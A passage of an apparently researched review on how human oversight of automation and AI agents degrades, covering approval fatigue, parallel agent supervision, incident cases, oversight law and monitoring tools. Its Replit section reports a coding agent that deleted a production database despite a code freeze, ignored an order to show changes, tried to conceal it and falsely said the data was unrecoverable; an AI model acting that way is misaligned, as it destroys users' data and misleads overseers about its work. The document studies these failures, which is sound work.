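Code review leaves fuller records, because reviewers can write comments as well as approve. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between a request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half.

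Approvals of agent-written changes may have risen because reviewers learned to trust code that deserved it, gave in to a growing workload, or became habituated and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

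The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to criticise. The share of reviews without approval fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If people commented only in those reviews, and left as many comments per review as before, this fall alone would reduce comments by 20%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that most of the decline could follow from the extra approvals, whatever their cause. The records also contain no direct measure of code quality, so the higher approval rate could be justified if the agents improved.

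*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, tested whether comments became less varied, technical or constructive as reviewers gained experience. It found no significant decline in any of these, although a more sensitive measure showed changes in individual reviewers' style. A change in style does not necessarily mean less attention, and a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment.

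### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to requests as they approve more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to asking users before every command or file change, and reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

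The difference suggests that people judge the plan more carefully than its steps. But rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes, and a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that runs a test.

A high approval rate does not by itself demonstrate fatigue. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a reviewer who catches every dangerous one will still approve 99.9% of all requests, almost the same rate as a reviewer who approves everything without reading.

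For a controlled coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the study replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

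The decline fits approval fatigue, but some of it could reflect differences between people, since those who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. A single dangerous request among many harmless ones is also easy to miss, as the prevalence effect predicts. Even so, the result suggests asking for permission often provides much less protection than it appears to.

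Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Yet 60% of respondents said they blocked agents from making unapproved system changes in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. The figures come from different groups, and a person may block such changes at work but bypass the checks on a private project.

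Anthropic published its newer figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. The check became the default for new sessions on several plans in August. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval worked badly, but the testers' results are hard to dismiss for that reason alone. Future approval rates will not be comparable with these figures, because people will see fewer requests and a different selection of them.

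### Supervising several agents at once

Developers waiting for one agent often start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people in their research organisation at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. On average, they estimated that 45% of their coding time involved parallel sessions and 49% a single session. Eight participants said they typically ran three sessions. The most anyone had run at once on their own machine was eight, though one participant had also delegated small jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

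Supervising the extra sessions filled the time developers would have spent waiting. One developer with five or six sessions running was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Another said switching between features would soon leave their brain "fried", and a third could not remember what they had told an agent in another window. To cope, people gave agents separate parts of the code, kept written logs and arranged their screens so they could see every session. Ten of the 14 people could check all their sessions at a glance.

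Questions and errors needed the quickest response, but developers still overlooked them more often than any other signal, and some returned to a session to find that it had been stuck. Cummings and Mitchell would call this a lost-awareness wait, which made up most of the waiting in their aircraft simulation. Poorly separated tasks also created extra work. One developer spent more time reconciling overlapping changes than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another.

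Long and colleagues then built a tool that identified dependencies between tasks, logged each session and showed on a dashboard which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers each ran agents on two projects of six tasks, one with the tool and one without it, with a limit of 20 minutes per project.

| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
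| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |

People therefore supervised about one more agent with less reported effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The dashboard could show them which agent needed help, but they still had to understand that agent's work to know what to tell it.

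The experiment does not show which part of the tool helped. Participants also watched a short video on how to supervise parallel work before using it, and that advice may account for some of the gain. More importantly, neither condition required them to review the code or merge the changes, which were among the most demanding tasks in the interviews. A developer responsible for code quality might have to spend much of the time saved reading the additional agent's code.

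Running many agents is also still far from universal. In the Stack Overflow survey, 68% preferred predictable setups with a single agent to more complex ones with several. The people at OpenAI and the developers at Microsoft who run many agents in parallel have unusually good access to these tools.

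## Four case reports from operations

Accident and incident reports show what happened after somebody failed to notice a bad decision, which usage records rarely do. These reports cover only the few events that somebody thought worth investigating. In the four cases here, a spacecraft planned its own activities, an airliner followed a route its pilots had just changed, missile batteries classified targets by rules set before a war, and a coding agent chose which commands to run.

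### Remote Agent on Deep Space One, 1999

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent two goals and let it run parts of the Deep Space One spacecraft. According to its builders' report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the goals were to spend an hour every day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

An onboard planner worked out the rest. Determining the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids, so the planner got the list of asteroids from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added turns to point the camera. A second component, the executive, broke each task into commands and sent them one at a time. A third compared the commands with sensor readings to diagnose faults.

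Engineers on the ground could not know exactly when each event would happen, so they produced a file of predictions to decide when to staff each desk. Their screens showed the plan's progress on a timeline, the state of the hardware and how much searching the planner was doing. They also ran a copy of the planner on the ground, partly to reassure colleagues who were less comfortable with the planner than with the other components.

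Even with these tools, the engineers had an incomplete view. While making its first plan, the planner abandoned and retried many more partial plans than it had in a ground test the day before, which worried the team. They later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the ground. The plan was correct, but engineers can use a ground copy to predict a planner's decisions only if both have the same data. The timeline display also showed some of the plan's progress incorrectly because it could not handle missing messages. The engineers could not communicate with the spacecraft at all while it was photographing asteroids.

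The test began at about 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Remote Agent replanned after a simulated camera fault, took its pictures and started the engine. At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop as expected. According to a notice from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reproduced in Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999), the component issuing commands had stopped while other parts of the software kept running. The spacecraft appeared healthy, so the main sign of trouble was the missing command. People can notice a missing command only if they know when to expect it, which is harder when the spacecraft generates its own schedule.

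The team sent simple commands through the executive to gather more information, then ended the test. By late afternoon they had found the cause. The executive ran several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Its code lacked a critical section, a safeguard that stops one thread from interfering with another during a sensitive operation.

A typical fault of this kind begins when thread A checks for a signal from thread B and finds none. Before A starts to wait, B sends the signal and then waits for a reply. A then waits for a signal it has already missed, so each thread waits for the other indefinitely. This is a deadlock, and whether it happens depends on which thread acts first. Remote Agent's two threads deadlocked in the same way.

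JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes a team member saying that the program had run about 3,000 times on Earth without this fault. If the flight had been like those runs, the chance of the fault appearing would probably have been no more than about one in 1,000. Either the team was very unlucky or, more plausibly, the timing of events in space differed from that in the tests. Repeated testing is a poor way to find such faults. Two years earlier, researchers had found an error of the same form in the software with a tool that checks possible orderings of events.

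The team wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because nobody had tested it enough. They judged the problem unlikely to recur during a shorter test and prepared a procedure in case it did. During Friday's six-hour test, a different problem occurred when a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The error was harmless, and Bernard and colleagues concluded that the two tests together had met every objective. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk on debugging the software, Garret (2012) also called the experiment a technological success, but "a political disaster".

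The case is weak evidence about the out-of-the-loop problem because the people monitoring it had built the software and the tests were short. It does show how much work even expert monitors may have to do. They noticed a single missing command but needed most of a working day to explain it.

### American Airlines flight 965, 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 from Miami flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, published its findings in the *Cali Accident Report* (1996).

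The pilots had loaded an approach to runway 01, where the airline's flights almost always landed. The aircraft's flight management computer could follow a route by itself and draw it on a map display. It had much less freedom than Remote Agent because it only worked out a path to the destination the pilots entered.

The first problem began when the controller cleared the flight to Cali and asked the crew to report passing Tulua, a radio beacon on the way. The captain took this as permission to fly directly to Cali and entered it in the computer, which then removed every waypoint in between, including Tulua. The captain had in effect replaced a list of steps with a goal. The aircraft could still reach Cali, but the display no longer showed the waypoints that the pilots could have used to track their progress.

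The controller then offered the pilots a different runway, which they could approach without flying past the airport. The flight had left Miami late, and they accepted within four seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:35:28 | The captain tells the first officer that he has entered the direct course to Cali |
| 21:36:31 | The controller offers runway 19 |
| 21:37:29 | The captain asks to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near the runway |
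| 21:38:49 | The first officer asks where they are |
| 21:39:30 | The pilots discuss which beacon to fly to, and the captain calls for a right turn |
| 21:40:40 | The captain still cannot find Tulua in the computer |
| 21:41:15 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 21:41:28 | The cockpit recording ends |

Investigators listed eight tasks that the change of runway created. The pilots had to find and study another chart, enter and check new data, recalculate speeds and altitudes, and descend faster, all while watching their course and talking to the controller. Just over two minutes after the pilots accepted the runway, the first officer no longer knew where they were.

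By then, one of the pilots had selected the wrong beacon. The chart labelled the Rozo beacon "R", but typing R into the computer produced a list of 12 other beacons. Romeo, near Bogotá and about 130 miles away, was at the top. Both beacons used the letter R on the radio, but the database could not give them the same identifier, and Romeo had it because Bogotá was the larger airport. The pilots could have found Rozo only by typing its full name, which nobody had told them. The pilot confirmed Romeo without the other's approval, which the airline required, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains while continuing to descend.

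The display showed where the aircraft was about to go. When investigators repeated the entry in a simulator, a dashed line pointed off the map to the east-northeast and became solid once they confirmed the change. But the display did not show mountains, and it showed beacons behind the aircraft only if a pilot asked for them. The captain kept looking for the Tulua beacon after the aircraft had passed it.

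About two minutes before the crash, the pilots noticed they were heading the wrong way and turned right. But by then they had flown east for about a minute while descending, and a mountain stood between them and the runway. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the wrong heading but had not comprehended what it meant at their position and altitude. An operator who catches a planner's error can likewise make things worse by correcting it without first working out what has changed.

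Aeronautica Civil explained sympathetically why the captain kept using the computer. It often confused pilots, who usually solved the problem by persisting. They had also learned to expect that the computer would either work or fail completely, so the captain probably assumed he was using it wrongly. Under stress, his attention narrowed to finding Tulua.

The official causes nevertheless concern the crew. They planned the approach badly, did not abandon it as warning signs mounted, lost awareness of their position and the terrain, and did not return to basic radio navigation. The vanishing waypoints and mismatched names are listed only as contributing factors. Boeing had already written software that kept the waypoints on the display, but the airline's aircraft did not have it.

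Better training might not have been enough either. American Airlines had taught more than 95% of its pilots about a similar crash near Kathmandu, and investigators thought these two pilots had probably taken the course. The airline had also begun telling pilots to turn to their charts when the computer confused them. The crew apparently did not recognise the situation the course described. Terrain warning systems can help even a crew that does not realise it is lost. According to FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, the accident led regulators to require them in airliners.

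### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at threats. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. In separate incidents, the batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

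The computer recognised an anti-radiation missile mainly by its flight path and lack of reply to an electronic identification signal. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, criticised the preset criteria as far too broad because they covered many missiles used around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent to a base in Kuwait.

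The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the identification signal, most likely because of a power failure that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Patriot crew followed their rules and fired at the aircraft.

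Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British inquiry put it at about one minute, but Hawley's 2007 analysis for the US Army, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may count from different moments. The inquiry thought that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the crew could not know that, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

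After this incident, commanders added a check that contributed to the next one. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that Patriot fires only with an operator's permission in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. Commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone would have to take a second look before a missile could launch.

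Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer had either forgotten or did not know, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F/A-18. An approval step gives little protection if the person giving the order misunderstands what the order will do.

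The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles during a campaign with some 41,000 coalition flights. It also engaged two friendly targets by mistake, which was 18% of its 11 engagements. Had there been 900 enemy missiles, the same two mistakes would have been only about 0.2% of engagements. An operator's trust in an alarm should therefore depend on the number of real threats as well as the quality of the software.

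The Board also blamed identification equipment that performed "very poorly" and weak links between air defence systems. It recommended giving operators more control, although it judged the missile defence itself a substantial success.

Hawley's 2007 analysis reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but software upgrades had not fully fixed this and operators' training did not cover it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Bainbridge warned of similar losses, though here the choice of training seems to have mattered as much as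 the automation.

The general who commissioned Hawley's review described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". More control would help such an operator only if they had time to use it. After the second incident, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific authorisation before firing. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, so the rule effectively kept Patriot out of combat. By 2017, he had come to think it was unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. His conclusion fits the evidence on boredom better than the Board's recommendation does, but it leaves open what should replace the operator's judgement when a friendly aircraft looks like a missile.

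### Replit's coding agent, 2025

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had told the agent to freeze the code and, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), to show all proposed changes before making them. An article reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he returned to the project and found the agent had erased his database of business contacts. He was not watching when it happened, so he could not stop it.

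Lemkin's company, SaaStr, gives its account in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. The agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, then tried to conceal what it had done and wrongly claimed that the data was unrecoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds the live data, and called this unacceptable. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development and production databases and working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that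 Masad also said the company had backups.

In his early posts, Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool that ignored all orders, while Masad focused on what the agent had been able to reach. SaaStr's later account moved towards Masad's view and named access to the live database as the biggest issue. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that, days after the deletion, Lemkin was advising people to be certain which data an agent can touch.

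Restricting the agent's access is the better first step toward preventing a repeat. In Miller's terms, the freeze was a prohibition, but it existed only as text that the agent had to interpret and follow. An agent might take a code freeze to cover the program but not its data. Without access to the live database, it cannot delete the data however it reads the instruction. Such a misreading would not explain why this agent also ignored the order to show its changes first, and neither Lemkin nor Masad established the reason.

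The agent's stated reason was that it had "panicked". It also rated the damage at 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A language model generated these answers when Lemkin questioned it, and they are poor evidence of what caused the earlier commands. Its answer about recovery was wrong, since Lemkin tried a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, and got his data back. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, stated that a rollback included database changes.

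If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data for good. A supervisor who was away when something went wrong may have to ask the system what happened, and needs a way to check its answer independently.

### Mechanisms and missing records

A single case can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, especially if investigators can reproduce it. The simulator tests confirmed that typing R would turn a Boeing 757 towards Bogotá. In a 2006 test of upgraded Patriot software, Hawley's team again saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft and many of the same human errors. Since these problems recurred with other crews, they are unlikely to have come only from the people on duty in 2003.

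Investigators can trace a mechanism only as far as the records allow. Flight 965's voice and flight data recorders did not capture what the pilots typed into the computer or saw on its map. Aeronautica Civil could not tell which pilot had entered R, and asked for future recorders to include such entries. The Defense Science Board complained that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. The public evidence on the Replit deletion is mostly statements and screenshots from the two parties.

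Incident databases can introduce errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, records a "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page more carefully states that the agent "reportedly" ran the commands. Anyone counting serious losses from such entries would need to check them against later accounts.

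### Why four cases cannot give a failure rate

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. Two mistakes in 11 engagements is 18%, but two in 41,000 coalition flights is about one in 20,000. The first figure matters to an operator deciding whether to trust an alarm, and the second to a pilot deciding whether to fly. Neither is precise. Even if the 11 engagements were a fair sample of future ones, the true share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

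The other cases don't even give a total against which to compare the failures. There is no accident investigation when a pilot types R, sees the line pointing the wrong way and cancels the entry, and no news story when a coding agent obeys a freeze. Reports therefore overrepresent the occasions when supervision failed and omit most of those when it worked. Remote Agent is a partial exception, because NASA had planned the test and would have reported on it whatever the outcome.

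For the same reason, a feature that several accidents share is not necessarily a cause. The pilots of flight 965 accepted a late change of runway, and Aeronautica Civil thought it likely that both had accepted similar offers before and landed safely. To estimate the danger of a late change, researchers would have to compare flights with and without one, including those that ended normally.

### Judging operators after the event

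An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 incident because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning how it ended. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, since the system had reported a missile.

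Hindsight can also make a warning look better than it did at the time. In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automating air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley deserves some credit for describing the risks 11 years in advance. But people rarely go back to warnings about accidents that never happened, so one successful prediction doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

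The findings on flight 965 raise the same difficulty. Investigators listed many cues that should have made the pilots abandon the approach, including their trouble finding beacons in the computer. But they acknowledged that the computer often confused experienced pilots, who usually resolved the confusion by carrying on. If that confusion was harmless on 999 flights out of 1,000, it would have been a weak warning on this one, however clear it looks in the transcript. Cockpit recordings from flights that landed safely would show how often crews were just as confused.

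## Rules and design proposals for keeping supervision workable

Lawmakers and designers have to decide in advance what a supervisor should do. European and American rules both require people to oversee automation, but some of the duties depend on the supervisor still watching. Several recent proposals aim either to keep supervisors alert or to give them less to watch.

### Oversight duties under the EU AI Act

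Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but it does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that postponed it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

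Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives a standards committee time to set out how providers can comply. Companies must already support "AI literacy" among staff who work with these systems.

The Act exempts military systems, so it would not cover the naval sea search. Recruitment is a better example. Suppose an employer's recruiter tells an agent to shortlist ten candidates for a nursing post and returns at the end of the day. In the meantime, the agent decides how to weigh experience and whom to reject. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the duties in the left-hand column.

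| Duty | Could the recruiter do it after stepping back? |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Yes, if they learned this before the run |
| Monitor for anomalies | Only through alerts, and an unfair but tidy shortlist may trigger none |
| Stay alert to automation bias | With difficulty, because they see the agent's ranking before forming their own |
| Interpret the output | Yes, if the agent kept its reasons and the rejected applications |
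| Disregard or override the output | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Intervene or reverse | They cannot intervene while away, and may be unable to reverse rejections already sent |

The employer could make most of these duties feasible by having the agent keep full records and wait for approval before rejecting anyone. Monitoring is the hardest duty to reconcile with leaving the agent to work unattended. Training in AI literacy would help the recruiter ask better questions, but they still could not see a decision the agent never recorded.

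### Judgement about the use of force

The US rule for autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, puts more weight on decisions made beforehand. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Department of Defense summary adds that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

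These duties come from the January 2023 version, which the Congressional Research Service described as the latest in March 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued one.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes three categories of weapon: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a human "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. It would instead emphasise the judgement people make when they authorise force before deployment.

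On that reading, a commander who sets the target, area and time limit and then loses radio contact can still have done their duty. But the commander judged the situation at launch, and the longer the system replans for itself, the less that judgement may fit the situation in which it fires. Appropriate care also requires knowing what an order will do, and the officer in the second Patriot incident did not know this.

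A June draft text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would set a stricter standard. Under it, policy would be to use autonomy as much as practicable while providing "continuous and rigorous human oversight". A commander who had stepped back or had no communications could not meet that standard in its ordinary sense.

The 2023 directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so a search planner on an unarmed boat would fall outside it, even if the planner's choice of which vessels to examine determined what an armed ship later attacked. CSIS argues for treating the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring some of a planner's sub-goals under the directive.

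### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

A rule that requires someone to supervise an agent does not keep them able to do it. In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervisors have to follow the agent's plan, judge each decision as an expert would and foresee the consequences, usually while doing their own work. Approval fatigue weakens their attention within a session, and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described weakens their judgement over a longer period.

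The evidence that this happens with AI agents is still fairly limited. Much of it comes from students, people writing essays with AI, or users' own accounts of losing concentration. These findings make a decline plausible, but testing for it directly would require following the same overseers for months and measuring how many errors they caught.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop, in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert reviewer approves 90% of sound plans and 40% of flawed but fluent ones, while a tired reviewer approves 95% and 90%. The gap between sound and flawed plans shrinks from 50 percentage points to five, so approvals become a much weaker guide to which plans were good. If fluent summaries still get more approvals, training will favour fluency. This could happen without anyone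 intending it. The paper presents the loop as a risk and does not demonstrate the whole of it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The proposed remedies include changes to software and to how organisations schedule and reward the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi do not report a trial of their own, so the evidence for each remedy comes mostly from research in other settings.

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
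|---|---|---|
| Deliberate pauses | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's, or says what evidence would change their mind | Studies of AI-assisted decisions and AI search |
| Help in regaining awareness | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the related changes together | Transparency experiments, with mixed results |
| Rotation | People move between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted work | A 1996 experiment on moving tasks between people and automation |
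| Skill practice | People regularly do the underlying job without AI | Mainly an inference from evidence of skill loss |
| Planted errors | Known mistakes test whether the overseer is still checking | Useful for measuring attention, less clearly for improving it |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Software checks whether the overseer asks for more information as stakes rise | None yet; a new proposal |
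| Comparing the agent's style with the user's fatigue | Analysts check whether output becomes more confident or easier to skim as the user tires | None yet; a new proposal |

Deliberate pauses have some of the most direct support, but early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. A company that judges its product by user satisfaction might therefore remove an effective pause.

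Rotation can conflict with the need to regain awareness, because each new overseer needs time to understand the state of the work, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. If people watched for 30 minutes and needed 15 minutes to prepare, they would spend a third of their time on handovers. Longer shifts would reduce that share but require people to stay attentive for longer. Rotation therefore seems better suited to work with natural breaks than to a search whose plan keeps changing.

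Anthropic's dangerous-command test with professional testers was in effect a planted error, and most of the testers approved it. Planted errors can expose poor checking, but it takes many to judge one person. An overseer who catches eight out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. At one planted error per 50 requests, even that rough estimate takes 500 requests. People may also learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

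Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use them to assess performance, and reviewers who knew they were being timed could leave a page open longer without reading it. The paper also recommends separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and removing targets for output volume. These changes may matter more than another on-screen warning if reviewers currently lose out by being careful.

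### Adaptation, better tools and better agents

People may adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change, which is a reasonable concern but does not rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers, which may be a sign that people are adapting.

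Better explanations and logs can help, and several of the remedies Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose are tools. But tools alone won't solve the problem, because they can't give overseers breaks or the expertise they lack. A tired person may also not read an explanation carefully, and a wrong explanation can make a bad decision look sensible.

The objection that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. It also overlooks that users can want conflicting things from the same agent. Even a very capable planner cannot infer from skill alone whether a particular commander would rather save fuel or stay hidden on a given mission. Better agents would still reduce the number of errors an overseer has to catch, so the need for constant vigilance depends on how good the agent is and how much harm a mistake could do.

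### Setting limits in advance in the STARS programme

If people cannot watch everything, designers can try to guarantee that the automation will not break certain safety limits. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a US Air Force research programme that applied this approach to satellites inspecting other spacecraft. A neural network chooses how the satellite should thrust or turn. A separate program, called run time assurance, checks each action and changes any that would break a safety limit.

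One version of the checker makes the smallest change that keeps the satellite safe. In a simplified example, a satellite must stay at least 50 metres from another spacecraft. With *d* as the distance in metres, *v* as the closing speed in metres per second and *a* as a chosen constant, the checker requires

*v* ≤ *a*(*d* − 50)

If *a* is 0.01 per second, the satellite may close at 1 metre per second from 150 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 60 metres. If the network commands 3 metres per second at 150 metres, the checker limits it to 1. The limit falls as the satellite approaches, so the satellite slows down well before it is too close.

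The programme developed checks for 14 constraints on matters such as temperature, battery charge, fuel and pointing sensors at the Sun. In the prototype interface, the operator can rank constraints by dragging tiles, set their values and turn them on or off. A ranking is easier to give than the numerical weight in the earlier route example, but it contains less information. With a ranking alone, the operator can put separation above fuel but can't specify whether a tiny gain in separation justifies using half the tank.

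The researchers had hoped to let operators change the weights on the mission's goals in flight, but the method was not ready. Operators instead choose among networks trained beforehand, such as a fuel-saving one or a more aggressive one. They therefore have more control over safety limits than over goals. For example, a satellite could stay within every limit but spend its time inspecting the wrong side of its target.

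The checker should free the operator from watching each manoeuvre for a possible collision, though the operator still needs to notice when it intervenes too often. In training experiments, networks trained with a checker came to rely on it in risky situations unless the training penalised its interventions. A planned timeline would show the operator when and why the checker intervened. The interface figures are mock-ups, and Hobbs and colleagues left studies with operators to future work. The programme has therefore produced evidence about the control software, but not about whether the display reduces workload or improves awareness.

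### Mixing task and goal delegation at sea

The Dutch naval study *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) divided authority by type of decision in its interfaces for supervising a fleet of uncrewed boats. With task delegation, the software ranked possible tasks and the operator chose one. With goal delegation, the operator supplied goals, and the software generated tasks and started the best one. The operator could step in only after the task had begun.

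Two naval experts tried both designs in a scenario that built up from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither design was clearly better throughout, so the researchers combined them:

- The software gathers and interprets information by itself, but the operator can inspect the unfiltered data.
- It ranks possible actions and explains its ranking, and the operator can create a different action.
- It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, but asks before a safety-critical or escalatory action.

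Two other experts then evaluated the mixed design and also favoured different levels of automation for different stages. This is weak evidence that the mixed design is better, because there were only four experts and different pairs assessed the uniform and mixed designs. Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated its claimed benefits, including lower workload and better awareness.

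In the researchers' example of how approval might work, a safety-critical action can go ahead either after the operator approves it or when a visible veto period expires, so if the operator is away, the lack of a response counts as permission. The design also lets planners lock critical tasks to "human-approved" execution, but that protects an absent operator only if the lock requires an actual response.

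Somebody must also decide beforehand which actions are critical. A turn to avoid another friendly boat is probably routine, but vehicle B's inshore turn in the sea search could be classed as routine too, because it is only a change of route. The researchers warn that switching between modes may leave operators unsure who is in control.

### AgentMonBench: finding the decisions a user should check

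Sorting decisions in advance fails when nobody anticipated the important one. A monitoring model could instead read an agent's work and pick out the choices that the user should review. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests how well models do this in software engineering. It has three parts of 100 examples each.

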